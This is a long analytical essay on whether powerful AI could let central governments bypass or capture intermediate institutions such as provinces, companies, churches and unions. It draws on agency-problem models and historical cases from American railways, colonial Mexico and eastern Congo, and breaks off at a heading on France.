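# Does powerful AI erode the institutions between the state and the individual?

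## What intermediate institutions are and how AI might erode them

An intermediate institution, or intermediary, is a lasting body that stands between a central state and the individual and has some authority, members or resources of its own. Examples include provinces, cities, companies, churches, trade unions and charities. Central governments have long relied on such bodies to collect taxes, keep order and look after the poor. The people and money that made these bodies useful also often made them hard to control. One argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) may be ending this dependence. With enough capable software, a central government could watch, serve and punish each person directly. The state would then no longer need intermediaries, so they would lose much of their power to resist it.

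Writers define intermediate institutions differently. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2016), in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, includes everything from the family and the church up to provincial government. The sociologist Peter Berger and the clergyman Richard John Neuhaus preferred a shorter list. In their 1977 pamphlet *To Empower People*, they used "mediating institutions" for the smaller groupings between a person's private life and the "large institutions of public life". The chief ones, according to *Mediating Institutions*, a First Things review of the pamphlet's anniversary edition, were neighbourhood, family, church and voluntary association.

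That list omits city governments and companies, but any account of the state's reach should include both, since a government usually has to go through one or the other to tax a worker's wages or read a suspect's messages. Families and neighbourhoods matter less here because they have no officers a ministry could send an order to, and the argument about AI does not depend on them.

This leaves four kinds of institutions. Territorial institutions, such as the states of a federation, provinces and cities, govern a place. Corporate institutions are companies, including the banks and telephone operators that hold records on nearly everyone. Religious institutions have members and a doctrine that, in most countries, does not come from the government. Civic institutions are the large group that remains, including unions, charities, professional bodies, political parties and independent universities.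 These categories overlap, since a church hospital, for example, also charges for services as a company does, but the overlap matters little here.

### What these bodies do

Four tasks recur across all kinds of intermediate institutions. They carry out the state's orders, as when a bank reports a large cash deposit or a county runs a national election. They shield people from the state. For example, a telephone company may insist on a warrant before it hands over a call log. They organise people to act together, which is the main purpose of a union. They also provide services such as water, schooling and burial.

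Intermediate institutions use the same means to carry out the state's orders and to shield people from it. The county that runs an election, for example, has the clerks and the voter rolls, so it is also the body best placed to refuse an improper instruction about the count. Whenever a government relies on others to do something, it gives them the chance to do it slowly, differently, or not at all.

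### Borderline cases

The words "of its own" are the most important part of the definition. Levy recounts that Robert Molesworth, a seventeenth-century envoy to Denmark, came home convinced that the Lutheran church's subservience to the state had worsened the country's slide into despotism, and that Catholic independence from the state might support liberty. A subservient church still has members and buildings, so it still counts as an intermediate institution, but it has very little authority of its own, and a king can use its pulpits much as he uses his ministries.

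A city police force is part of the city government, not a separate intermediary. Whether the city or the central state controls it depends on who appoints the chief, who pays the officers, and whose orders prevail when the mayor and the interior minister disagree. If the minister wins every such dispute, the force belongs to the central state, even if its badges carry the city's name.

A cloud company, which rents out computing power and storage, qualifies as an intermediate institution. It has customers instead of members, but it has property, staff and a legal right to contest some official demands. It is an awkward case because the state may be one of its customers, so the same firm can supply systems that central government runs on and also contest its demands. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington research institute,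 found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed US federal AI systems for which agencies disclosed the developer.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes political parties as turning social demands into organised competition for state power. By that description, an opposition party is a civic intermediary. A governing party is partly inside the state, and the sole legal party of a one-party state picks the officials, so it counts as part of the central power.

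A national ministry falls outside the definition because it is part of the central state, but it shares some features with intermediate institutions. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2014), a political science paper, treats government bureaucracies as internal intermediaries. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, gives a practitioner's reason for seeing them that way. In a talk, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he said the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern because offices scatter decisions and hoard information, and nobody can really direct millions of employees. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) regard this partial independence as a structural feature of modern government and worry that perfectly obedient AI agents would end it. Their concern is with checks inside the central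 state, including Congress and the courts. This is closely related to the argument about cities, companies and churches, but a government could lose its internal checks while its provinces stayed strong, or the reverse.

### Direct rule, indirect rule and state capacity

Under direct rule, the central government's own officials or systems deal with each person, as when someone renews a passport at a national passport office. Under indirect rule, the central government leaves taxing, policing or judging to a body it does not fully control. For example, when someone buys a coat in Europe, the shop collects value-added tax as part of the price and passes it on to the treasury.

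The treasury must then trust the shop's books or pay somebody to audit them. That expense is a monitoring cost, which is what a ruler spends to learn what subjects and agents are doing. The shopkeeper would also rather keep the money. This is what social scientists call an agency problem, a gap between what a ruler wants and what the person or body acting for the ruler does.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. When a parliament sets a speed limit, for example, state capacity strongly affects how many drivers slow down. A government can build that capacity through its own staff or rely on others for it, so it can have high state capacity without ruling directly.

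Most real arrangements mix direct and indirect rule. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), a study of how stronger political units govern weaker ones, places the two on a continuum according to how much authority the stronger unit delegates. Rulers can also move along this continuum, as *On the Origins of Direct Rule* shows in a study of armed groups in eastern Congo. A group that takes over a village at first has the chief collect taxes on its behalf. Over time it collects more of the taxes itself and takes over the judging of disputes from the chief, who need not be deposed for this to happen.

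### Four senses of "erode"

The case of the chief shows why the word "erode" needs care. Suppose a county decides who qualifies for a national housing benefit, pays it out and hears the appeals. Parliament could abolish the county and divide its territory into ministry districts, which would be erosion in the plainest sense and visible on any map.

The ministry could also bypass the county. Tenants would apply through a national app and receive the money directly from the capital. The county would still mend roads and elect a council, but it would have no say in housing. This is displacement, in which the central government takes over an intermediary's task.

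The county could instead keep the task but lose its discretion. Its staff would still sign the letters, but the ministry's software would make each decision and the rules would forbid staff to depart from it. This is capture, in which an intermediary survives but carries out the centre's decisions.

Finally, a body can run out of members or tasks without any decision by the government. For example, people might join a tenants' association because it helps them fill in forms. If a chatbot fills in the forms instead, some members will stop paying dues. After a few years, the association may still have a name and a bank account but no members to call out on a rent strike.

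Only abolition removes an institution from the official register. One that the central government has bypassed or captured, or that most people have stopped taking part in, can remain listed for decades. Counting provinces or registered churches therefore reveals very little about erosion. It is more useful to ask who makes the decisions, whether local staff can refuse to carry them out, and how many people still take part.

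The senses of erosion also differ in what remains afterwards. A bypassed county still has a council and a budget and might regain the task it lost, while a captured county still handles every case but cannot protect anyone.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rulers use intermediaries because direct rule is costly.
2. When direct rule gets cheaper, rulers displace intermediaries.
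3. AI makes direct rule much cheaper.
4. Intermediaries check concentrated power.

Therefore, AI tends to remove a check on concentrated power.

The premises about rulers are claims about history and incentives. Their reasoning is similar to that of *AI and Leviathan Part III*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group. The essay explains the shape of institutions by how much money and effort it takes to bargain, find information, monitor people and enforce rules. On this view, if those amounts change enough, the institutions change too.

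O'Keefe and colleagues call AI, as companies now develop it, "a centralizing technology", because one organisation can control data centres and trained models far more easily than it can control the skills of millions of people. Rozenshtein adds that no agency has ever had the staff to pursue every violation of a rule, so some leniency was unavoidable and officials had to use enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations to pursue. Once a system can detect every violation, a government will be lenient only if it chooses to be.

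The premise about checks is a claim in political theory, and even people who take intermediate groups seriously disagree about it. Levy (2014) argues in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* that these groups can threaten individual liberty as well as protect it.

The four premises also leave a step unstated. A government that wants to save money has a reason to take over tasks it was paying for or depending on, which are mostly carrying out orders and providing services. But intermediate institutions check power by shielding people and organising them. The argument therefore has to assume that bodies which lose their administrative work also lose the ability to resist. That is plausible for a county whose whole staff runs national programmes, but less obvious for a church, which could hand all its schools to the ministry and still gather a large crowd in public.

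This argument is easy to confuse with two others. Hartzog, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, worries about the rule of law, universities and the free press, and about the human relationships inside them that let them adapt and stay legitimate. That worry would stand even if AI made ruling no easier. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AI might produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that surveils and controls too well, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors with AI of their own. The four premises lead only towards the despotic outcome.

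### What counts as powerful AI

Powerful AI here means AI that can do most of the administrative, analytic and enforcement work that officials now do. Some well-known definitions set a higher bar. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, pursue a task alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Bullock and colleagues require only a system that matches or beats nine in ten skilled adults at many kinds of mental work.

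For a government, the more important items on Amodei's list are probably the number of copies and the ability to finish a job unattended, since processing a housing claim does not require a Nobel laureate. With these, a ministry could give every tenant in the country an AI caseworker, all following the same instructions.

The AI uses that governments currently disclose are much more modest. US agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Typical ones summarise documents, look for patterns in data, make predictions or answer questions through a chatbot. By Brookings' count, agencies classed only 445 of them, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage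 of development were still pilots or had not reached deployment. However, 170 of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement, a core function of the state.

The inventory omits the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, as FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, points out. This is a large gap because those agencies are more likely to have surveillance tools than the agencies that report.

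In the parts of government we can see, AI mostly helps an official with one step of a case, and the official or a contractor does the rest. Powerful AI would handle the whole case, from the first form to the final payment or penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the best available systems had not yet fundamentally transformed the US executive branch, and suggested that bureaucratic inertia, as well as the limits of the technology, might be a reason. In January of that year, Amodei thought powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Rozenshtein thinks the date matters less. He argues that tools that already exist, or soon will, are enough to concentrate presidential power. If so, direct rule could become easier one office at a time, well before any system meets Amodei's description.

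## Why rulers govern through intermediaries

The first premise of the argument is that rulers use intermediaries because direct rule is difficult. A king who leaves a province to a governor gives up some revenue and some control, so he needs a reason to do it. The reason economists and political scientists usually give first is that someone who lives in the province can see what people there grow, earn or plot, while the king cannot.

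### The agency problem

Suppose a king relies on a governor to collect grain. When little grain reaches the capital, the king cannot tell whether the rains failed, the farmers were idle or the governor stole some of it, but the governor can. The governor can therefore report a poor harvest in a good year and keep the difference. If the king punishes every poor harvest, he will sometimes punish an honest governor for a drought. He could send inspectors, but they cost money and the governor may bribe them, so up to a point it is cheaper to let the governor keep a share. Part of that share may be autonomy instead of grain, such as the right to choose his own judges or to go easy on his friends.

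*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) formalizes this reasoning. The model starts with a tenant who farms state-owned land. The harvest is large only if the tenant works hard and natural conditions are good. The state sees the harvest but not the effort. It also sees a signal of conditions, such as the height of the Nile flood, and this signal is correct with probability *q*. The signal is uninformative at *q* = 0.5 and perfect at *q* = 1. The state can pay the tenant a bonus for a large harvest, and it can evict the tenant if the harvest is small despite a signal of good conditions.

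The state will sometimes evict a tenant who worked hard. If conditions are good with probability *p* and the signal is right with probability *q*, the chance of this in any year is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If good and bad years are equally likely, a state whose signal is right 60% of the time would evict a hard-working tenant one year in five, and a state whose signal is right 95% of the time would do so one year in forty. Replacing a tenant is expensive, so a state with a poor signal gives up on eviction and relies on the bonus. The tenant then keeps more of the crop and in practice holds the land securely. A state with a good signal threatens eviction, pays less and collects more.

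Much the same applies in the model when a governor stands between the king and the farmers. The governor keeps a larger share and his autonomy unless the king can also see what the farms are doing, in which case he keeps a smaller share and can lose his post. Mayshar and colleagues use this to explain why the pharaohs, who could judge a harvest from the flood, kept their provincial lords weak. In southern Mesopotamia, local elites could see the farming but a distant king could not, and the cities' elites kept their power despite repeated attempts to unify the region. The theory fits these cases well, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be.

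Keeping order raises the same difficulty as collecting grain. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent riots, terrorism or tax evasion. After a large riot, the government cannot tell whether the local authority was negligent or unlucky. In the model, its best policy is to leave the local authority alone most of the time and send in force after the worst disturbances, even though this hurts both sides. Interventions recur, but each is temporary because the government will bear the expense only if it expects cooperation to resume. The ruler therefore loses more under indirect rule than the intermediary's share of the revenue. A government that could see how hard the local authority had tried would not have to punish it for bad luck, so better information would also reduce the losses from indirect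 rule.

The governor may also side with the people he is supposed to tax. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, the study of armed groups in eastern Congo, borrows a model of this from the economist Jean Tirole. A village chief knows what the villagers can pay, and they can bribe him to keep quiet about it. To prevent that, the armed group has to make honesty worth more to the chief than the bribe. As the group learns more about the village itself, the chief's extra knowledge may become worth less than it costs to keep him honest. The group can then save money by going around him, even if it still knows much less than he does.

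### A worked example

Suppose a province yields 100 a year. An intermediary collects this and keeps 30, so the ruler gets 70. If the ruler governed directly, inspectors, clerks and police would cost 45, leaving only 55, so the ruler delegates.

Now suppose the cost of direct rule falls to 20. Direct rule leaves 80, which is better than 70, so the ruler has a reason to remove the intermediary. The intermediary can save itself only by accepting 20 or less.

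This assumes that nobody resists. If removing the intermediary provokes strikes or a tax revolt that costs the ruler 15, direct rule leaves the ruler 65, and the ruler keeps the intermediary. If the resistance costs 5, direct rule leaves 75, and the ruler removes the intermediary unless it accepts 25 or less.

In general, the ruler delegates as long as

*s* < *c* + *r*

where *s* is the intermediary's share, *c* is the cost of seeing and administering the province directly, and *r* is the cost of overcoming resistance to the change. Cheaper information lowers *c*, but it may do nothing to *r*. An intermediary with loyal followers can survive a large fall in *c*, while one that nobody would miss depends entirely on *c* staying high.

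The intermediary can concede autonomy as well as money. A governor might keep his post by admitting a royal auditor or by letting the capital appoint his judges. If he concedes enough, the result is capture. In this example, cheaper direct rule may simply leave intermediaries with worse terms rather than lead to more direct rule.

In a poor district that yields only 40, a chief who keeps the same 30% costs the ruler 12. Direct rule would cost 20, so the ruler is better off keeping the chief, even though direct rule pays in the richer province. Unless direct rule costs less in smaller districts, intermediaries should last longest where there is least revenue to collect.

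The example also assumes that the ruler cares only about revenue. A governor who keeps 30 might spend it on soldiers, and a king who fears this may remove him even at a loss. An intermediary's ability to resist therefore makes removal more expensive but also gives the ruler a stronger motive for it.

### Appointed officials are agents too

Direct rule does not end the agency problem, because the ruler's own inspectors also see things that the ruler does not. Myerson (2021), in *Local agency costs of political centralization*, compares officials who answer to local residents with officials whom an autocrat appoints. The autocrat may prefer to keep an official who steals from public services, as long as the official passes on part of the proceeds. In the model, the autocrat values better services only when residents respond to bad ones by cutting investments that he could tax. In the worked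 example, direct rule costs 45 to run and might also reduce the 100.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe a related trap for centralised states. In each period of their model, the central government decides whether to delegate local affairs to an agent with better expertise, whether to supervise that agent, or whether to take over. The government wants to retain local expertise and prevent the agent from enriching itself or slacking, but it cannot achieve all three at once. One long-run outcome is recurrent centralisation, in which the centre repeatedly takes back control. If that is right, some displacement of intermediaries will be temporary, because a government that takes over local affairs may find that it needs the local knowledge it has lost.

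### Organisation already in place

An intermediary also saves the ruler the work of building an administration. A conqueror can govern a kingdom that already has courts and tax collectors by giving orders to its king, but scattered villages have no central ruler to command. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, by the political scientist John Gerring and colleagues, proposes more generally that the more centralised a weaker political unit already is, the more indirectly a stronger one will tend to rule it, other things being equal. Gerring and colleagues applied this hypothesis to the age of imperialism and to present-day nation-states.

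According to Müller-Crepon's *Continuity or Change?* (2020), British rule in Africa fits the theory and French rule does not. His shorter article for the African Economic History Network, which has the same main title, gives the details. In places that had centralised governments before the conquest, such as Buganda and the emirates of northern Nigeria, the British drew larger districts, sent fewer administrators and left local treasuries with bigger budgets. In south-eastern Nigeria, which had no such governments, they appointed "warrant chiefs", whose power came mainly from the colonial decree that created them. In French colonies, this pattern is absent or reversed. Two thirds of precolonial states in British colonies had an indigenous ruler throughout the colonial period, compared with one third in French colonies.

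Müller-Crepon traces the French preference for direct rule to a centralised administrative blueprint, a republican ideology aimed at transforming the societies France governed, and greater administrative resources. Only the resources fit neatly into a theory about costs, because a government that believes in uniform rule may remove intermediaries even when keeping them would be cheaper.

Ideology explains less about the differences within a single empire. After the British annexed Punjab in 1849, they governed its farming districts directly, at least nominally, but shared control with local elites in its tribal areas (Naseemullah and Staniland, 2016). They did so even though both areas were under the same chief commissioner until 1901. The paper, *Indirect rule and varieties of governance*, attributes such differences to calculation by officials with limited money and troops. In 1920 Sir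 Hamilton Grant, who governed the North West Frontier Province, discussed a proposal to pay a tribal militia more and described himself as "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary".

Rulers considered more than revenue. Naseemullah and Staniland find that the British wanted security at low cost on unstable frontiers, with no clear revenue motive. They also reject the assumption that every modern state wants to control all of its territory directly. Some governments have decided that a remote region was not worth controlling directly. A fall in the cost of direct rule won't change that decision unless the cost drops below what the region is worth to the government.

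### Legitimacy

People may obey a priest or chief in matters where they would ignore or fight an official, because they think the official has no right to decide. A ruler who works through the priest or chief gets obedience that better records could not produce.

The Congo study offers unusually detailed evidence. Its researchers surveyed villagers and local experts about each chief's customary standing, management skills, charisma and supernatural powers. On average, 56% of respondents believed their chief could control the rain. The researchers combined the answers into an index of the chief's power and compared it with what armed groups delegated when they first took over a village. Groups left more of the work of judging disputes and running the village to powerful chiefs. They also delegated more when the chief shared the villagers' ethnicity, and less when he shared the armed group's.

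Taxation did not follow this pattern. Chiefs organised the head tax in 68% of episodes, but the researchers found no sign that groups relied more on powerful chiefs for taxes than on weak ones. Legitimacy may matter most where people have to accept a decision, as in a land dispute, and less where armed men can demand money. The evidence is suggestive at best, since these comparisons rest on just over 100 episodes, some of which villagers recalled after 25 years.

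A ruler can also use an intermediary's legitimacy to win acceptance, then later govern without the intermediary. Some chiefs held public meetings to persuade villagers to accept the armed group. These campaigns dwindled over the years, and the researchers think they had helped make the groups' gradual move to direct rule possible. The chiefs still kept some of their role, however, and the groups left slightly more tax collection to them over the same period.

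An intermediary's legitimacy may depend on having tasks to perform. *The Limits of Indirect Rule*, Siroky and Mueller's paper on Corsica, links legitimacy partly to the intermediary's role in distributing resources from the centre. In *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Letsa and Wilfahrt (2020) compared people on either side of the internal border in Cameroon that once separated British from French rule. People on the formerly British side were more likely to act locally and saw their local institutions as more legitimate, although the evidence that their chiefs had more power was mixed. This suggests that governing through local bodies can create legitimacy as well as draw on it. A local body that loses its tasks might therefore keep its standing for a generation before losing it in the next.

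### Popular unrest

Legitimacy is one reason removing an intermediary can provoke resistance. In the late 1960s and early 1970s Mobutu, the ruler of Congo, issued decrees to abolish customary authority because he wanted to govern directly. Resistance was so widespread that he gave up.

Popular discontent protects intermediaries only up to a point. *Social elites, popular discontent, and the limits of cooptation* (Broman 2021) models a ruler who pays a respected elite to endorse his policies, and applies the model to the Ottoman Empire. When the ruler and the people want similar things, the people will comply anyway, so the elite can demand nothing for its endorsement. As their aims diverge, the endorsement becomes more valuable and the elite can demand more. Beyond a certain point, the people will refuse to comply whatever the elite says, and the elite loses its bargaining power. Governing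 through the elite therefore works only when discontent is moderate, which gives the elite a reason to exaggerate the discontent, but not by too much.

Some scholars have argued that rulers turn to direct rule when mass resistance is very likely, and others that they do so when it is very unlikely. In *Indirect rule and mass threat*, Broman (2023) presents a model in which either can happen, for different political reasons. The model also implies that the same change in circumstances can push one ruler towards direct rule and another away from it.

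In the worked example, *r* includes only the extra resistance from removing the intermediary. Contented people may not resist its removal, and people who are about to revolt anyway may do so whether or not it is removed. In either case *r* is small, and the intermediary is easiest to remove. However, Broman's 2021 model assumes that people can organise resistance without the elite's help. Where a union or a church does the organising, removing it might weaken a revolt that was already coming, which would give the ruler another reason to do so.

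### Councils and consent

Lack of information could also force a ruler to share power at the centre. *Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage 2020) argues that rule by an executive together with a council arose independently in a large fraction of human societies, and was more likely where rulers had difficulty knowing what people produced. Rulers lost revenue if they guessed too low and provoked refusal to pay if they guessed too high, according to a Democracy Digest item on Stasavage's work. Council members knew more about local production, and they gained a say in policy in return for their cooperation.

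To test this, Ahmed and Stasavage used a standard dataset of societies documented by anthropologists. They looked at how much the land's suitability for farming varied within a small area, since more variation would make output harder for a ruler to guess. Councils were more common where the land varied more. This is only a correlation, and societies on such land may differ in other ways.

Their other result bears more closely on AI. Instead of relying on a council, some rulers could build a bureaucracy to measure what each area produced. The evidence suggests that such a bureaucracy could replace a council, so better information about production may have allowed rulers in these societies to govern without consent.

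Even a perfect estimate of the harvest would not have solved all of a ruler's problems. According to a Cato Institute review of Stasavage's book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, rulers without a bureaucracy also had trouble collecting taxes, and pure coercion failed if people could move out of reach. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington.

### What cheaper information would change

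Easier access to information would remove the most familiar reason for indirect rule. A ruler who can see the harvest does not need to pay a governor or consult a council to learn its size. Some local knowledge would still be valuable because it is never recorded. For example, a parish priest may know which of two families with the same income is in trouble.

To replace a ready-made administration, a government needs information and someone to decide cases, send payments and deal with people who do not comply. A government with excellent data but few officials would still want a county or a bank to act for it, and might use the data mainly to supervise them. This reason for indirect rule would disappear only if administration itself became cheap. Myerson's problem of dishonest appointees would also have to shrink, which could happen if software replaced many of the appointees.

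Legitimacy would remain a reason to govern through intermediaries for longer. A villager won't accept an official's verdict in a quarrel with his neighbour just because the official knows exactly what he earns. The Congo evidence suggests that rulers can acquire legitimacy in time, but the armed groups there did so with the chiefs' help. Rulers' own beliefs about how a country should be governed also seem to have mattered in French Africa, and those beliefs don't depend on how easily a ruler can get information.

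The effect on resistance depends on what the ruler learns. Records of crops and wages make a province easier to tax but do little to stop a revolt. Records of who meets whom, and who is calling for a strike, can also make resistance easier to suppress, because the ruler can arrest a few organisers before anyone else joins in. An intermediary that has survived because of its followers is therefore in much more danger from surveillance of people than from better economic records.

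The premise that rulers use intermediaries because direct rule is costly holds up if "costly" covers more than watching and administering. Rulers also delegate because people will not obey them, or because removing the intermediary would start a fight. Anyone who considers only the difficulty of getting information will predict the end of many intermediaries that rulers still have good reason to keep.

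## What happened when earlier technology made direct rule cheaper

The second premise is that rulers displace intermediaries when direct rule gets cheaper. This means that a central government will place its own officials in more places, or give them more to do, once it can supervise them more cheaply, and that existing intermediaries will lose work as a result. The first can happen without the second, for example when a ministry opens a tax office in a town whose council keeps doing the same work.

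Four historical cases bear on the premise: the United States in the railway age, Mexico after the Spanish conquest, villages under armed groups in eastern Congo, and France before and during the Revolution. New technology played a part only in the first two, so the others give some idea of how much can change without it.

### American railways

In the early nineteenth century, politicians in Washington knew little about what federal officials elsewhere were doing. Land Office inspectors typically visited each local branch once a year. One head of the New York custom house took an estimated $1 million or more in bribes and stolen funds between 1829 and 1838. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect custom houses, but visiting every office in the median district and reporting back to Washington took about 148 hours of non-stop travel. The same journey would have taken about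 half as long on the railways of 1890.

Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) tested whether faster travel led to a wider federal presence in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*. They digitised the government's published staff lists from 1817 to 1905, which name 304,441 people, and matched nearly all of them to the counties where they served. They left out the army, the courts and the Post Office. They also estimated the travel time from Washington to every county by stagecoach, boat and train in each decade.

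Federal employment in these records grew from 917 people in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. The share of counties with at least one federal employee stayed around 15% until 1859 and rose to about 60% by 1905.

Railways also made places richer, and a government has more reason to open an office where there is more to tax. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties that had similar amounts of railway track and similar access to markets, but whose journeys to Washington had shortened by different amounts. For example, nobody built a railway in Adams County or Medina County, Ohio, between 1840 and 1860, and distant lines improved both counties' access to markets about equally. But in the 1840s the journey to Washington became 20% shorter from Medina and 4% shorter from Adams. In the 1850s it became 33% shorter from Medina and 48% shorter from Adams.

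They also looked at travel times to eight other large cities, including New York, Chicago and New Orleans. If trade explained the result, faster trips to those cities should also have brought in federal officials. But faster trips made no difference once they had accounted for local track and market access.

Had travel times stayed at their 1820 level, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been an estimated 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower in 1900. The 1900 difference equals about 400 counties, or about a third of the rise in that share from 15% to 60%, so most of the federal government's spread had other causes.

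Faster travel may have helped because Washington could answer local officials' questions sooner, but the details suggest that supervision mattered too. Faster travel brought in more managers and clerks, whose work is hard to judge from a distance, but had no significant effect on the number of manual workers, whom the government often paid by the day or by the job. It increased the presence of tax bureaus, where corruption was a particular risk, but had no significant effect on the War, Navy and Interior departments. A government that can check on its staff has less need to hire friends and relatives, and in counties that Washington could reach more quickly, fewer officials shared a surname with a colleague. After the Civil War, the government also employed more people born in the South in these counties, although it had reason to distrust them.

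The federal government seems to have delegated more when it could check what its managers did. Among counties with the same number of federal workers, those with a shorter journey to Washington were more likely to have a local federal manager. On average 32% had one, and a large cut in travel time (one standard deviation) raised that to about 44%. These managers still worked for the central government, so this is delegation within direct rule. But it is evidence against the idea that easier monitoring always moves decisions to the capital.

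The larger limitation is that the study measures the spread of federal officers, not whether states, churches or associations declined. The little evidence it has on this suggests that they need not have. As a county gained federal officials, it tended to have more state and local government employees as well. The two largest federal bureaus collected customs duties and taxes on goods such as tobacco and liquor, while states and local governments provided most public services, so federal officials seldom competed with them for the same work. Voluntary associations were also multiplying for much of this period. The American evidence therefore supports the claim that cheaper supervision extends direct rule, but not the claim that intermediaries decline as a result.

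### Silver and disease in colonial Mexico

Mexico is a better test of displacement. After the Aztec capital fell in 1521, the Spanish Crown had few officials to govern a large, distant territory, so it gave conquistadors and other settlers grants called encomiendas. The holder, or encomendero, could take tribute and labour from the people of an area, and in return had to defend it, collect taxes and convert the inhabitants to Christianity. The Crown later replaced many encomenderos with corregidores, salaried officials whom it usually appointed for a year at a time and could dismiss. An encomienda had no members, which made the encomendero more like the provincial governor in the agency model than like a church or city. But he had his own revenue and armed force, and the Crown took over his tasks.

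The Crown gained a new source of information in the 1550s, when refiners in Mexico began using mercury to extract silver from ore. Mexico had no large mercury mines, and from 1559 the Crown had a monopoly on supplying the metal. A pound of mercury produced roughly a mark of silver, a standard unit of weight, so officials could compare a district's mercury purchases with the silver it declared. They could also use mercury sales to learn about the wider economy, because a busy mine paid wages and bought food from nearby villages. If tribute fell while mercury sales rose, the collector could not easily blame hard times.

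Garfias and Sellars (2021), in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, compared mining districts with other districts between 1520 and 1650. Before the 1550s, the Crown took over encomiendas at a similar pace in both. Afterwards, the share under royal officials rose by 13 to 15 percentage points more in the mining districts.

Mercury also made mining more profitable, so the Crown may have expanded direct rule only to collect more revenue. To check this, Garfias and Sellars looked at cochineal, a red dye that was Mexico's most important export after silver. Its price tripled between 1580 and 1620, but the Crown gained no new way to observe how much each district produced. Direct rule did not spread faster in the districts that produced the dye. This is fairly good evidence that information mattered apart from profit. It isn't conclusive, because silver was especially important to the Crown,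 and by 1580 royal officials had already replaced many encomenderos, leaving fewer to replace during the dye boom.

Better information also gave the Crown a reason to seek more of it. A report that an official was lazy was more useful when he was a corregidor, whom the Crown could dismiss, than when he was an encomendero who held the district for life. Over the next two centuries, the Crown opened new royal treasuries that brought mining districts closer to a tax office. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (Garfias and Sellars 2024), the later journal version, reports that these districts also received more post offices. One improvement in monitoring can therefore lead to others, and a small initial difference between two districts can grow.

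Information was only part of the explanation, because the Crown had wanted to curb the encomenderos long before it could track silver. It issued its first decrees against them in 1523. The New Laws of 1542 went further, but King Charles I backed down after encomenderos in Peru responded by overthrowing the colonial government and executing the viceroy.

The decrees had failed to weaken the encomenderos, but epidemics then did. The Indigenous population of central Mexico fell by around 90% in the first century of Spanish rule. *From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars, 2017) argues that this loss weakened the encomenderos in two ways. The survivors were less able to rebel, so the Crown had less need of encomenderos to keep order. The encomenderos also lost most of their tribute, which left them with less to defend and less money to fight with. Many turned to farming or mining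 instead.

To test this, Garfias and Sellars compared changes in population and in direct rule across up to 158 districts between 1550 and 1645. Where a district's population fell by one standard deviation more, the share of encomiendas under the Crown rose by an extra 8.4 percentage points. But harsh encomenderos may have caused some of the deaths, which would distort the comparison, so they made a second estimate using the weather. A disease called cocoliztli tended to break out when heavy rain followed a severe drought, and tree rings record when and where that happened. When they used only the population loss that this weather predicted, the effect was 29 percentage points.

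The gap between 8.4 and 29 is large enough that the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Errors in the colonial population counts may have made the first figure too low. Cocoliztli also killed many healthy young people, who were probably the most likely to rebel, so its effect may have been unusually strong.

The encomienda survived well into the eighteenth century in the Yucatán, where the Indigenous population remained relatively dense. The Crown needed Spanish settlers to keep control there, but it had little else to offer them because the region had poor soil and few precious metals. In *From Conquest to Centralization*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Garfias and Sellars also mention other influences on the Crown's choices, such as a wish to target especially powerful elites.

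In the earlier worked example's terms, mercury lowered *c*, the cost of seeing and administering a district, and disease lowered *r*, the cost of overcoming resistance. The example also suggested that intermediaries should last longest where there is least revenue to collect. In Mexico, the epidemics destroyed revenue but still hastened the end of the encomienda, which suggests that the fall in resistance mattered more than the lost revenue.

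Direct rule became less direct over time. In the second half of the seventeenth century, the Crown started auctioning the office of corregidor. An official who buys his post wants to recover what he paid, so the auctions brought back some of the agency problem that salaried officials were meant to reduce.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The armed groups in *On the Origins of Direct Rule* moved towards direct rule without any new technology. The study covers 249 periods between 1990 and 2016 in which an armed group controlled one of 106 villages. These periods lasted only about four years on average. The researchers compared each group's early years in a village with its later years there, so fixed differences between groups cannot explain the change.

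The groups displaced the chiefs only as judges of disputes. They added tolls, market taxes and other charges of their own, but the chiefs kept collecting the head tax. Here direct rule grew alongside the existing authority, as it did with the American federal government.

The researchers attribute the shift partly to learning, which they infer from the timing and did not measure directly. If they are right, experience can make direct rule cheaper, as inventions can.

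These villages are unusual, however. The researchers sampled only places with a mine or cash crops, where there was something worth taxing, and chiefs had little protection against men with guns. The type of ruler also made a large difference. Chiefs were available to both domestic and foreign rulers, but they administered the village in 77% of the periods when the Congolese army or police were in control and in only 10% of those when foreign or foreign-backed groups were.

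### France before and during the Revolution

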